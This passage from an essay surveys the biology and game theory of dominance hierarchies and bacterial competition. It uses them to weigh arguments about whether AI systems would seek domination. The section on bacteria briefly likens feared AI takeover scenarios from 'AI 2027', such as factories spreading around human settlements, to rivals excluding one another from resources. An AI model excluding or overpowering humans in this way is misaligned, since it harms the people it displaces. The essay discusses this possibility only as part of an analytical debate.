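He also inferred emotions from the birds' faces, and wrote of a despot radiating "joy of satisfied pecking-lust". Later biologists kept his observations but stopped attributing such feelings to the birds. Most now use a definition from a 1993 review by Carlos Drews, in which one animal dominates another if it consistently wins their repeated hostile encounters and the other usually yields instead of escalating. Dominance is therefore a property of a relationship, so a hen can dominate one neighbour and yield to another. A hierarchy is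 the network of all such relationships in a group.

This definition depends as much on the animal that yields as on the one that wins. It also separates dominance from its rewards. Primatologists in the mid-twentieth century often used access to food or mates to measure rank, until they found that neither matched aggression very well. High rank usually, but not always, brings more offspring, so not every dominance relationship counts as domination in the sense of control that benefits the controller and harms another.

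Hierarchies also vary in steepness. In a steep or "despotic" one, the higher-ranked animal wins nearly every encounter, and in a shallow or "egalitarian" one it wins only somewhat more often than it loses.

### When fighting pays

Biologists have offered different explanations for why an animal such as a hen might give way without a fight. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz argued that animals limit their aggression so as not to endanger their species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price offered an explanation based on individual advantage. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, trace one of its ideas to Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well. The most successful strategy in the 1973 simulations was a "retaliator", which used harmless displays unless its opponent attacked.

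The hawk–dove game, which people often credit to the same paper, is simpler. Two animals of the same species compete for a prize that adds *V* to their reproductive success. A hawk fights for the prize. A dove shares it with another dove, on average, and retreats from a hawk. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning *V* or suffering an injury that costs *C*. With *V* = 2 and *C* = 6, the average results are:

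| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | (*V* − *C*)/2 = −2 | *V* = 2 |
| A dove gets | 0 | *V*/2 = 1 |

In a population of doves, a hawk gets 2 while the others get 1, so hawks spread. In a population of hawks, a dove gets nothing, but the hawks lose 2 each time, so doves spread. The mixture is stable where both do equally well. Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid environmental change in games*, find this point by writing *h* for the chance of meeting a hawk:

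*h*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *h*)*V* = (1 − *h*)*V*/2

The left side is a hawk's average result and the right side a dove's. Solving for *h* gives

*h* = *V*/*C*,

which is one third in this example. Hawks and doves then both average 2/3. If hawks increased to half the population, they would average 0 and doves 1/2, so selection would reduce their share again.

The animals would all do better if every one were a dove, getting 1 each, but hawks can invade a population of doves. The resulting level of aggression is set by the payoffs, and it benefits none of the animals. Trimmer and colleagues also point out some odd consequences. If injuries become more harmful, so that *C* rises from 6 to 10, and the animals adjust, the share of hawks falls to one fifth and the average result rises to 0.8. If the prize grows from 2 to 5 while *C* stays at 6, the share of hawks rises to five sixths and the average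 falls to about 0.4.

The result *V*/*C* holds only when the harm from an injury exceeds the value of the prize. Otherwise, the model predicts that every animal will fight. Young honeybee queens have little to lose by fighting, because at most one of them can inherit the colony and a loser has no other prospect of breeding. They fight to the death, although they are probably sisters. Some male fig wasps also fight dangerously inside the fig where they hatch, and injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge. Leimar and McNamara conclude that animals in nature hold back from fighting mainly because of the future they would lose by it, and less because of the fear of retaliation that Maynard Smith and Price had emphasised.

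### How a difference between rivals settles a contest

The basic hawk-dove game explains why animals hold back from fighting, but not why they form ranks. Two hawks still meet in one ninth of encounters, and no encounter affects the next. For ranks to form, rivals must differ in some way that both can detect.

The difference between the two animals can be trivial, such as which arrived first. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* describes a strategy called "Bourgeois", which fights when it owns the prize and yields when it does not. If each animal is the owner half the time, two Bourgeois animals never fight and average 1 each. In a population of them, a hawk wins 2 from intruders but loses 2 on average against owners, so it averages 0. A dove averages 1/2, so neither can spread. The reverse rule, where owners yield to intruders, would be just as stable in this simple model.

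Evidence conflicts on whether the speckled wood butterfly follows such rules. Males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In a field experiment, a researcher netted the male that held a patch, let another male move in, and then released the first. The new owner won every time, which suggested that the males were following a rule. But later observers saw returning owners usually win their patches back after a contest in the air, and males in a large cage persisted longer if they had recently met females nearby. Leimar and McNamara think that owners mostly win because they are better fighters or have more to gain.

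A difference in strength can produce a firmer order. *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* uses a version of the game in which the stronger animal is more likely to win. Suppose that it wins four fights out of five. If both animals fight, the stronger one gets an average of

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4,

and the weaker one gets

0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 6 = −4.4.

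The stronger animal does better by fighting whatever its rival does, and the weaker one does better by yielding. This holds when the stronger animal's chance of winning is above *C*/(*V* + *C*), or three quarters in this example. Below that, a stronger animal loses on average by fighting a rival that will not back down, so an order in which the weaker one wins can also be stable. This may partly explain why Schjelderup-Ebbe's despots were not always the strongest hens.

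When the same two animals keep meeting, both can use the result of their last fight to settle the next dispute. The loser yields, the winner doesn't have to fight, and they have a dominance relationship in Drews's sense.

### Winning, losing and learning

Many animals that have just won a fight are more likely to win the next one, even against a stranger, and many that have just lost are more likely to lose again. These winner and loser effects can turn a lucky first win into a lasting advantage.

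In a computer model called DomWorld, such effects alone allow some females to outrank males that start out stronger. When a group has many males, they often fight one another, and those that keep losing eventually rank below some of the females. The females rise in rank without any change in what they want. *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* uses this process to explain why females have more power in groups with a larger share of males, and argues that females support one another too rarely for coalitions alone to explain the pattern. Observations of vervet monkeys, capuchins, macaques and rock hyraxes fit the model.

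Winner and loser effects are common but not universal, and may not be enough to produce the orderly ranks of many species. Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, concluded from experiments on small groups of hens and cichlid fish that differences in strength are not enough either. Animals also watch fights between others and adjust their behaviour, which makes the order more consistent.

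*Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) presents a model in which ranks emerge from learning. The model has 2,000 groups of eight animals that differ in fighting ability. When two interact, each acts aggressively or submissively. Aggression brings a reward, but if both are aggressive they fight, and the weaker one suffers the larger penalty. An animal becomes more likely to repeat an action that went better than it had learned to expect. It learns about each opponent separately but also applies part of what it learns to opponents it hasn't met, which produces winner and loser effects.

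Leimar and Bshary let features of the animals' learning, such as its speed, evolve over thousands of generations. They varied how much reproduction depended on rank and how much of that share went to the top animals. Hierarchies formed in all twelve versions, and nearly every pair settled its relationship in its first contest. The correlation between rank and fighting ability was usually 0.85 to 0.89, but it was 0.75 to 0.80 when only the top animal gained from its rank, because the order among the rest then mattered less.

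Each animal in the model learns only what happens when it is aggressive towards a particular opponent, and has no concept of a hierarchy. The penalties are as important as the rewards, because when Leimar and Bshary removed all the penalties for fighting, the animals kept fighting and no hierarchy formed.

A sceptic can fairly reply that the model already contains a drive, since aggression is rewarding in itself and the size of that reward evolves by natural selection. In *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) also found that animals which learn while competing for resources readily evolve biases in how they value different actions. The models still count against claim (b), that domination needs the psychology of humans or other social mammals, because a reward for acting aggressively is far simpler than a wish for status. They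 do not test claim (c), that domination arises only by natural selection.

Real animals may not need to know much about rank either. *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies* (2018) compared patterns of attack in groups of many species. In 133 groups, or 77%, animals attacked those ranked below them without focusing on any particular ranks. In another 38, they concentrated on close rivals or on animals far below them, which takes more information about rank. Groups of the same species sometimes differed, so a simple pattern in one group doesn't prove that the species is incapable of a more complex one.

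### Wasps, ants and fish

Female *Polistes dominula* paper wasps often start a nest together in spring. *Novel Insights into the Ontogeny of Nestmate Recognition in Polistes Social Wasps* reports that they form a linear hierarchy, in which the top female stays on the nest and lays most of the eggs while the others do the work. She therefore controls both labour and reproduction, with a brain smaller than a grain of rice. The subordinates may also benefit, since one of them can inherit the nest if the top female dies.

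In the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, rank determines which females breed, whereas most ants have a separate queen caste for breeding. It is one of about 100 ant species that have lost their queens, and all its females have the same body form. *The role of juvenile hormone in regulating reproductive physiology and dominance* describes how the alpha female keeps high-ranking workers from breeding by boxing them with her antennae and blocking theirs. Queens of *Leptothorax acervorum* in Spain fight for the chance to breed, as do queens of the related *L. gredleri*. *Queen dominance and worker policing control reproduction in a threatened ant* found that the queens that later laid eggs were both more aggressive towards other queens and more popular with the workers that fed and groomed them, so workers probably influence which queens breed.

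Insects do not use testosterone. Their dominance often involves juvenile hormone, whose effects differ between species. *Hormonal modulation of reproduction and fertility signaling in polistine wasps* reports that the hormone is linked to both dominance and fertility in dominant founders of *P. dominula* nests, but to dominance and not fertility in the related *P. smithii*. In some queenless ants, it suppresses reproduction and lowers rank. *Krüppel-homologue 1 Mediates Hormonally Regulated Dominance Rank in a Social Bee* notes that nobody knows how far the mechanisms behind dominance in insects resemble those in vertebrates.

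Fish are closer relatives of ours, but still very distant. *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish* reports that sex-changing fish placed together in groups quickly formed a hierarchy ordered by size. Rank matters greatly in such species because the larger fish change from female to male. Yet the two top ranks did not differ significantly in aggression, so the top-ranked fish was not simply the one that attacked most.

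Like the raiding ants, all these animals live in groups, so they are evidence against claim (b) but not against LeCun's later argument about social life.

### Spotted hyenas and their potential allies

In most social mammals, males dominate females. Spotted hyenas are an exception, and popular accounts attribute this to unusually fierce females with masculinised bodies. In *Social support drives female dominance in the spotted hyaena* (2018), Vullioud, Davidian and colleagues tested whether allies matter more. They analysed 4,133 encounters between 748 hyenas from eight clans that researchers had followed for 21 years in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater.

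Vullioud and colleagues used family trees and past observations to predict which of two opponents each member of a hyena clan would support. The hyena with more potential supporters won almost every time, whatever its sex or weight, even though no other hyena joined in. Hyenas mostly support relatives, and males usually leave their birth clan when they mature, so an immigrant male has few allies. Female dominance was almost complete in clans with many immigrant males, but males won almost as often as females in clans where many males had stayed, according to Leibniz-IZW's *The power of social support*.

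The researchers interpret this as confidence based on the help each hyena expects. But a hyena could behave this way without counting its allies. Cubs take on their mother's rank in their first two years, and a young hyena that wins while its relatives are nearby could learn which clan members yield to it. Potential support predicts the winner, but that doesn't establish what either animal is thinking.

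*Evaluating drivers of female dominance in the spotted hyena* (2022) questions whether support is the whole explanation. It uses 30 years of observations of three clans in Kenya's Maasai Mara and counts the help that hyenas actually received. Females started more attacks than males, and males submitted more often without provocation. Adult females easily dominated immigrant males without help, and help made only a slight difference when immigrant males attacked females.

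The two results are partly compatible, since an animal that expects support may win without receiving it. But males that had stayed in their birth clan, among their relatives, also submitted more readily than females when attacked, which support alone does not easily explain. The Mara researchers conclude that both support and differences in temperament matter, and this seems the better reading of the evidence.

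### Power between the sexes in primates

Male bonobos are larger than females, yet females hold many of the highest ranks. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared six wild communities and found that females won 61% of 1,786 conflicts with males. The figure ranged from 18% in one community in 2016 to 100% in another in 1998, so female power is not a fixed trait of the species.

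Surbeck and colleagues used this variation to compare three explanations. Female bonobos did not have more power where males made up more of the group, contrary to DomWorld's prediction. They also did not gain power when more of them had the sexual swellings that signal possible fertility, even though it is then harder for one male to monopolise them. Only coalitions helped to explain the differences. Females won more conflicts in communities and years in which they attacked together more often, and 85% of those joint attacks were against males.

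The comparison of coalitions covered only 15 yearly records from five communities, and the strength of the result depended on the statistical model. It also does not establish whether coalitions gave females power, since powerful females might find it easier to form coalitions. But it suggests that animals acting together can dominate larger ones. Female bonobos usually leave the community they were born in, so unlike hyenas they often form coalitions with females that are not close relatives.

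Across primates, coalitions explain much less. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025) covers 121 species. Of the 151 populations with counts of contests between males and females, males won more than 90% in 25, females won more than 90% in 20, and neither sex did in the other 106. Females were not more powerful in species where they form coalitions. Coalitions could still explain differences among bonobo communities, because differences within a species can have other causes than differences between species.

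Whether males could monopolise females mattered more. Males had more power in species that live on the ground, where females find it harder to escape, and in those where one male mates with several females. Power shifted rapidly to males once they were more than 50% heavier than females. No monogamous species had strict male dominance. The "alpha-male psychology" that Pinker calls parochial is therefore parochial even among primates, at least in relations between the sexes, so male rule is a poor guide to what domination requires.

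### When hierarchies are steep, shallow or absent

A hierarchy tends to be steep when a few animals can keep something valuable from the rest. A fruiting tree or a good nest site is easier to defend than grass spread across a plain. Mates are easier to monopolise when they live close together and become fertile at different times, because one male can then guard them in turn. A dominant animal can also take less from a subordinate that can leave and feed elsewhere. Schjelderup-Ebbe's hens shared a yard, so they could not easily leave.

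In Leimar and Bshary's model, fighting increases as more reproduction depends on rank and as the top animals take a larger share. If low-ranked animals can breed without competing, they give up early and the lower ranks become less distinct, which can leave a clear winner above a poorly ordered group. Rainbow trout show some of this variety. *Integrating behaviour, physiology, and immune response to social stress in fish* describes groups in which one fish takes most of the food and others in which a few fish do.

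Monopolisation is only part of the explanation. Huchard and colleagues found that females had more power where fewer were fertile at once, perhaps because a fertile female has more bargaining power when fertile females are scarce. They had expected the opposite, because no male can guard all the fertile females when there are many. Group size may also matter. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* simulated the hawk–dove game and found that smaller groups were less aggressive.

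Some animals have no clear hierarchy. Male northern muriquis, large monkeys of Brazil's Atlantic forest, spend much of their time together and rarely fight over food or mates. In titis, sakis and their relatives, males and females seldom have contests, so researchers have little evidence for ranking them. Many other animals live alone or in loose flocks and rarely meet the same rival twice.

Strauss and colleagues nevertheless write that nearly all animal societies have some type of dominance hierarchy. Both statements can be true, because "societies" leaves out solitary animals and loose flocks, and a hierarchy can be so shallow that it hardly affects who eats or breeds. Biologists are also more likely to publish hierarchies for species that fight often enough to provide data. So the objection is right that living things don't generally strive for rank. Ranks tend to appear where rivals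 meet repeatedly and can gain by excluding one another.

### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador supported their claim that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate with observations about elephants, orangutans and testosterone. They wrote that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies or matriarchal leadership. Fieldwork supports what they wrote about hierarchies. In 2017 Shermin de Silva and colleagues compared female Asian elephants in Sri Lanka with female African savannah elephants in Kenya. They found no clear order among the Asian females, while the African females ranked by age. The Sri Lankan habitat is more productive and its climate steadier, so the elephants there may have less reason to compete.

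This comparison supports LeCun and Zador's argument about intelligence, since both species are highly intelligent but only one population had a clear hierarchy. Wasps also support it, because they form hierarchies with very little intelligence. But the comparison weakens LeCun and Zador's suggestion about testosterone, because the African elephants with the clear hierarchy are also female.

Their claim about male elephants is better supported. Bulls periodically enter a state called musth, in which their testosterone rises sharply, and a bull in musth can displace a larger one that is not. Their description of orangutans is also broadly right, since adults spend much of their time alone and males sometimes fight over females, but it omits that males, which weigh about twice as much as females, often force them to mate. Solitary animals can still dominate one another. In the solitary primates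 that Huchard and colleagues studied, females won an average of 82% of their contests with males.

LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance-seeking "is more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence". This is probably true in many vertebrates. Testosterone helps predict rank in birds, and in many mammals more aggressive males have more of it. Bonobos also fit this pattern. Male bonobos do not have the rise in testosterone that male chimpanzees have when competing for mates, and researchers have not found them using aggression to coerce females in the populations studied.

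Spotted hyenas are a poor fit for the idea that testosterone makes animals seek rank. When a male joins a new clan, his testosterone rises, but he also becomes extremely submissive and drops in rank below all the females and native males. In the Mara clans, these low-ranking immigrants still father the vast majority of the cubs. The hormone may therefore prepare a male to breed without making him seek rank, at least where seeking it would fail. Testosterone and rank can also be correlated because winning a contest raises testosterone, as it does in some species.

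The drives of mammals are still real. A male baboon or chimpanzee competing for rank has hormones that affect his aggression, brain regions that respond to the status of others, and memories of whom he has beaten. LeCun and Pinker describe this part of nature correctly. An animal without these traits might compete less, or differently, in the same group. Drives are therefore among the proximate causes of domination in mammals. Payoffs and the chance to monopolise resources help to explain why selection favoured those drives and why their effects vary so much between groups.

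## Bacteria that keep rivals from resources and space

A bacterium is a single cell with no nervous system, so it has even less psychology than a wasp or a newly hatched cuckoo. Many bacteria still kill their neighbours or deprive them of food, and microbiologists can often trace the behaviour molecule by molecule. Microbiologists write about weapons, retaliation and suicide, but as with "mafia" and "queen", these words describe effects and imply no intention.

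### Toxins released by bursting cells

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, makes toxins called colicins that kill related strains. Colicin genes sit on plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the chromosome. Many of these plasmids carry one gene for the toxin, another for an immunity protein that protects the cell from it, and a third for a lysis protein that breaks open the cell's membrane. The cell has no other way to release the toxin, so it dies when it releases it.

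According to Gee and Sharp (2026), in *Bacterial weaponry and the ecological factors of competitive success*, the toxin enters another cell by binding to a surface protein that normally imports a nutrient, such as iron or vitamin B12. The victim's machinery then pulls the toxin through the outer membrane. Some colicins open a pore in the inner membrane. Others go further in and cut up the cell's DNA or the RNA it needs to make proteins.

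A colicin works only on cells with the right surface protein, and these are mostly close relatives of the producer. Close relatives are also the most likely to need the same food, and *Metabolic ecology of microbiomes* notes that weapons should help most against such close competitors.

A cell that bursts leaves no descendants, so selection should eliminate bursting unless the cell's relatives benefit. In a colony growing alone, only a small fraction of the cells burst. The others are clones of the dead cells and carry the same immunity gene, so they survive the toxin and can grow into the space it clears.

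### Iron that rivals cannot use

Almost all organisms need iron. It is plentiful on Earth, but where there is oxygen it forms compounds that barely dissolve. Many bacteria therefore secrete siderophores, small molecules that bind iron very tightly, and take the loaded siderophores back in through proteins on their surface. *Determination of the molecular basis for coprogen import by Gram-negative bacteria* explains that each of these proteins accepts only one siderophore or a group of related ones.

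A neighbour without the matching receptor protein cannot use the bound iron, so a siderophore that supplies its producer with iron can also deprive the neighbour of it. *Magnitude and Mechanism of Siderophore-Mediated Competition at Low Iron Solubility* tested this with a siderophore from *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that often infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. This siderophore binds iron more weakly than others do, but it strongly inhibited bacteria that lacked the matching receptor, even when solid iron was present. This can happen only if the siderophore captures dissolved iron faster than the solid iron dissolves to replace it.

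When two species secrete different siderophores, the siderophore that is more abundant or binds iron more tightly gets most of the iron. *Iron acquisition strategies in pseudomonads* suggests that this could have led to an arms race, which would explain why some siderophores bind iron so tightly. According to *Receptor uptake arrays for vitamin B12, siderophores, and glycans shape bacterial communities*, the soil bacterium *Streptomyces coelicolor* increases its secretion of at least 12 siderophores when those of related species compete with it.

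*Multi-omics analysis of interspecies interactions in a soil Streptomyces community* describes a strain that constantly secreted large amounts of siderophore in a rich medium, even though it grew about as well there without any. This surplus may have evolved because it keeps iron from competitors. But competitors with a suitable receptor can take it up too. *Context-dependent siderophore exploitability shapes microbial community structure* therefore treats siderophores as shared, private or competitive depending on which neighbours can use them.

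### A molecular syringe

Some bacteria use the type VI secretion system to inject toxins directly into a neighbouring cell. It resembles the tail that some viruses use to attach to bacteria and inject their DNA. Gee and Sharp report that about a quarter of Gram-negative species, which have two membranes, carry the genes for at least one such system.

The cell first builds an anchor in its own membrane and a base that holds a sharp spike. A tube surrounded by a sheath then grows from the base across the inside of the cell. When the sheath suddenly contracts, it drives the tube and spike out of the cell, along with the toxins attached to them. The cell then takes the contracted sheath apart and reuses the pieces. Sister cells usually survive a hit because they make the matching immunity proteins.

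Species differ in when they fire. *Vibrio cholerae*, which causes cholera, fires in random directions whether or not anything is there. *P. aeruginosa* mostly fires after another cell has hit it, from the place where it was hit. Smith, Brodmann and colleagues (2020) simulated contests between these strategies in *The evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria via the type VI secretion system*. They found that a cell that fired back once for each hit usually lost to one that fired at random. The retaliator always fired second and never fired at unarmed competitors.

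When the retaliator fired back twice, the result reversed, and it won at every firing rate and cell density in the simulations, as long as a cell could survive one hit. Smith and colleagues then watched real cells and found that *P. aeruginosa* fired several times for each attack from *V. cholerae*. Unlike the punishment that cowbirds may inflict on warblers, this retaliation does not depend on the other side giving in. The random attackers in the model never change their behaviour, so the retaliator gains only by killing them.

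### Competition sensing

A *P. aeruginosa* cell appears to fire back when its membrane is disturbed, so it does not have to recognise an enemy. An antibiotic that disrupts membranes also sets off the response. *Initiation of H1-T6SS dueling between Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (George, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports that when sister cells repeatedly build this weapon, a type VI secretion system, towards each other, a second type VI system in the same species starts the exchanges.

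Competition sensing is the idea that bacteria detect competitors by the harm they cause. Stress responses help cells repair damage or survive a shortage, and in many species they also switch on toxin genes. The biologists who proposed the idea predicted that stresses competitors do not usually cause would not have this effect. Consistent with this, they found that cell damage and lack of nutrients often increase toxin production, while heat and osmotic stress very rarely do.

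A protein called LexA normally keeps a bacterium's colicin genes switched off. Damage to the cell's DNA removes LexA, and the cell starts to make colicin. Since many colicins damage DNA, an attack by one strain can make another strain release its own toxin.

In *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare*, Granato and Foster (2020) measured how many cells respond in this way. To tell cells that burst themselves from cells that the foreign toxin killed, they used a green protein that appeared when a cell switched on its colicin genes and a red dye that entered only cells that had burst. They then exposed a colicin-producing strain to fluid from a culture of another strain whose colicin damages DNA.

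At the highest dose, most cells died too quickly to respond, and only about 6% burst. At a 1% dilution, about 85% burst. At a still lower dose, 22% burst, because more cells survived and kept dividing. Where two colonies grew side by side, 97% of the cells about half a millimetre behind the edge burst, compared with under 1% of those more than 1.2 millimetres away.

Selection can explain such mass death because the cells would have died even without bursting. Granato and Foster gave the same toxin to cells that could not burst, and these cells also died at the doses that cause mass bursting. A doomed cell therefore loses nothing by bursting, so by Hamilton's rule selection favors bursting if it benefits the cell's surviving clones at all.

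Other responses are more defensive. Lories, Roberfroid and colleagues grew *Salmonella* with competing strains in a biofilm, a dense layer of cells on a surface (*Biofilm Bacteria Use Stress Responses to Detect and Respond to Competitors*, 2020). The *Salmonella* responded by increasing the activity of genes for building the biofilm, tolerating antibiotics and invading the lining of the gut.

### Why a surface favours the killers

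In 1981 Lin Chao and Bruce Levin showed that colicin producers displaced sensitive bacteria in well-mixed liquid only if the producers were already common. In soft agar, a jelly in which each cell grows into a colony that stays in place, producers could win even when they started rare.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a sensitive cell leaves 100 descendants if no toxin is present, while a producer leaves 90 because some of its descendants burst. In liquid the toxin spreads evenly, so the harm it does depends on how common producers are. Suppose that when producers make up a share *p* of the population, the toxin reduces a sensitive cell's descendants by a fraction *p*/2, to 100 × (1 − *p*/2).

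| Producers' share | Descendants of a producer | Descendants of a sensitive cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99.5 |
| 20% | 90 | 90 |
| 50% | 90 | 75 |

The producers decline if their share is below 20% and take over if it is above. The killing also frees nutrients, but mixing spreads them among all the survivors, so they raise both columns in the same proportion. In general, producers need a share above *c*/*k*, where *c* is the fraction of growth they lose and *k* is the strength of the toxin (0.1 and 0.5 here). A stronger attack lowers the threshold, and *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions* reports that strains that produce a lot of colicin could win even in mixed liquid when they started out rare.

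Now suppose 100 cells each start a colony on a plate, with enough nutrients around each for 100 descendants. One of them is a producer. Its toxin kills the two nearest sensitive colonies, and it takes half the nutrients they would have used, while colonies further out get the rest. The producer now has nutrients for 200 descendants. A tenth of these burst, leaving 180. The 99 sensitive founders leave a total of 97 × 100 + 100 = 9,800 descendants, an average of 99 each. The producer does far better, although it began as 1% of the population, because much of the space it clears goes to its own kin.

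In *The evolution of short- and long-range weapons for bacterial competition*, Booth, Smith and Foster (2023) compared a weapon that needs contact with one that diffuses, using simulations and *P. aeruginosa* colonies on agar. The contact weapon could help a strain that was heavily outnumbered. The diffusing weapon was highly effective when attackers were common and densely packed, but in the simulations it never let a few attackers invade an established layer of sensitive cells.

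This seems to contradict Chao and Levin, but the difference probably comes from the layout. A lone cell in soft agar can grow into a colony before it has to compete, so producers are common in their own neighbourhood even if they are rare on the plate overall. In an established layer, each attacker has sensitive cells on all sides from the start. Too much separation can also protect sensitive cells. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* explains that strains growing in separate patches may fight only along the boundaries.

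Most natural habitats are more like the plate than the flask. Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Spatial structure* that a bacterium often interacts only with cells a few cell lengths away. They cite an estimate that this range is about 20 micrometres (a fiftieth of a millimetre) in soil.

### Killers, resistant cells and sensitive cells

Sensitive bacteria can become resistant through a mutation that alters the surface protein to which a colicin binds. Since that protein also imports nutrients, resistant cells often grow more slowly than sensitive ones. Resistant cells can still outgrow the killers, which carry the plasmid and lose cells by bursting. The three strains then form a rock–paper–scissors cycle, in which killers poison sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outgrow killers.

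In 2002 Benjamin Kerr, Margaret Riley and two colleagues tested whether three such strains of *E. coli* could live together. They placed droplets of the strains at random on a 31-point grid on agar plates. Every day they pressed each plate onto sterile velvet, then pressed a fresh plate onto the velvet, which transferred some of the bacteria in the same arrangement. They also grew the three strains in shaken flasks.

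On the plates, all three strains remained abundant for the whole week, or about 66 generations. Photographs showed killers advancing into patches of sensitive cells while resistant cells advanced into patches of killers. In the flasks, only the resistant strain lasted. The killers' toxin reached and wiped out all the sensitive cells. With no sensitive cells to hold them back, the resistant cells then displaced the killers.

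Kerr and colleagues also kept some bacteria on plates but scrambled their positions by pressing each plate onto the velvet several times at different angles. Again only the resistant strain survived. This shows that mixing caused the losses, rather than some other difference between liquid and agar.

Kerr and colleagues could not see one of the three chases because sensitive and resistant patches looked alike. The number of sensitive cells did not steadily fall, so they inferred that these cells were displacing resistant ones. They stopped the experiment after a week because new resistant mutants were arising among the sensitive cells, which could have changed the outcome.

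Later work has shown that three strains and a surface are not enough for coexistence. In *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, researchers put all three strains in one droplet and let them spread outwards. The sensitive strain died out, although the strains had the same rock–paper–scissors relationship. *Nutrient-responsive regulation determines biodiversity in a colicin-mediated bacterial community* found that the outcome also depends on the nutrients in the medium.

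Evidence from animals is more limited. Riley and Benjamin Kirkup reported similar dynamics among *E. coli* strains in the intestines of mice, but The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reported that other researchers were not convinced. David Gordon and colleagues had earlier followed *E. coli* in wild mice in Australia for seven months. Just under half of the more than 400 samples produced colicins. Production of the most common colicin fell while resistance to it rose, as the rock–paper–scissors account predicts. However, the study captured at most one part of a cycle.

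### Communities that leave nothing to eat

Bacteria can also keep newcomers out without weapons. In 2023 Frances Spragge, Kevin Foster and colleagues tested how well human gut bacteria prevent the growth of two pathogens, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and *Salmonella*. Single species gave little protection, but communities of up to 50 species could give strong protection. Some species that did little on their own were important within a community.

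Spragge and colleagues attribute the protection to "nutrient blocking", in which each resident species uses some of the nutrients that the pathogen could live on and so reduces what is left for it. A species that uses the last few of these nutrients can therefore make a large difference, even though it would leave the pathogen plenty of food if it grew alone. The researchers could predict which communities would be protective from the overlap between the nutrients that a community and a pathogen consume.

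None of the resident cells needs to detect the pathogen or respond to it. They only eat, and together they keep the newcomer out.

### Excluding a rival without controlling it

These bacteria only partly fit the definition of domination. They keep rivals from resources, but they seldom gain a rival's labour, as raiding ants do, or its care, as cuckoo chicks do. They usually gain only the space and nutrients that the rival would have used.

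Bacteria sometimes change what other cells do. A colicin that damages DNA can make a rival strain burst, but this releases more toxin, which tends to harm the attacker. Some disease-causing bacteria come closer to control when they use the type VI system on their host. Gee and Sharp list injected proteins that make host cells take the bacterium in, and others that lead the host to expel competing bacteria. But these proteins act on the host, and bacteria appear to direct a rival's behaviour much less often than they kill or starve it.

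The bacteria therefore support the claim that an organism can exclude rivals from resources without a nervous system or any idea of a rival. This claim is narrower than the one the ants and cuckoos support, but the evidence for it is stronger. Whatever makes a raiding ant search for host nests could count as a motive. A bacterial cell makes toxin when DNA damage removes a protein from a gene, and any definition of "motive" broad enough to include that would also include a thermostat. Claim (b), that domination comes from the psychology of humans or other social mammals, is therefore clearly false, at least for exclusion. This matters for the AI debate because some of the feared outcomes, such as the spread of factories around human settlements in *AI 2027*, are closer to exclusion than to command.

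This evidence weakens Heylighen's version of the objection less than Pinker's or LeCun's, because he traces values to the fragility of the living cell, and a bacterium is such a cell. Colicin producers complicate his account, though, since the cell that releases the toxin dies and only its relatives benefit. An organism can therefore exclude rivals without protecting its own existence, although natural selection still preserved the behaviour because the lineage survived.

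### What keeps bacterial monopolies in check

The most toxic strain does not take over everywhere, even if killing rivals clears space for its kin. Gee and Sharp note that researchers still disagree about how much bacteriocins, the wider group of toxins that includes colicins, affect natural communities. Some studies find a strong effect and others almost none.

One limit on these weapons is the harm they do to the attacker, most obviously when its cells have to burst. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, cells that fired too often lost to attackers that fired less often, because each shot slowed their growth. The best firing rate was lower still when patches of bacteria also competed to colonise new sites, since a strain can win its own patch but still produce few colonists. However, *No Apparent Costs for Facultative Antibiotic Production* found no measurable disadvantage for a soil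 bacterium that makes an antibiotic only when it is needed, and Gee and Sharp report that using the type VI system probably puts little or no burden on the cell.

Resistance in rivals is harder to avoid. Besides changing their surface proteins, bacteria can acquire the immunity gene for a toxin without the gene for the toxin itself. *Bacterial warfare is associated with virulence and antimicrobial resistance* (Sharp and Foster, 2025) reports many such "orphan" immunity genes in *E. coli*. *Horizontal gene transfer of molecular weapons can reshape bacterial competition* (Granato, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the genes for many weapons and the matching immunity can move between competing strains. A strain can therefore lose its advantage by passing on its own plasmid. Weapons that deliver several toxins at once, as the type VI system often does, are more difficult to resist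 with a single gene.

Resistant cells that make no toxin, which microbiologists call cheats, can also benefit from the killing. Gerardin, Springer and Kishony (2016), in *A competitive trade-off limits the selective advantage of increased antibiotic production*, grew colicin producers on agar with an equal number of cheats and many sensitive cells. Producer colonies cleared the sensitive cells around them and grew larger, but any nearby cheats also grew larger.

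In the numerical example, a cheat beside the clearing might take the half of the freed nutrients that the producer did not. If resistance did not reduce its reproduction, it would leave 200 descendants to the producer's 180, while a cheat far from any producer would leave 100. Producers would then do better than the average cheat only if fewer than 80% of the cheats lived beside a producer. This is why Gerardin and colleagues found that producers had the greatest advantage when sensitive cells were common and producers were rare.

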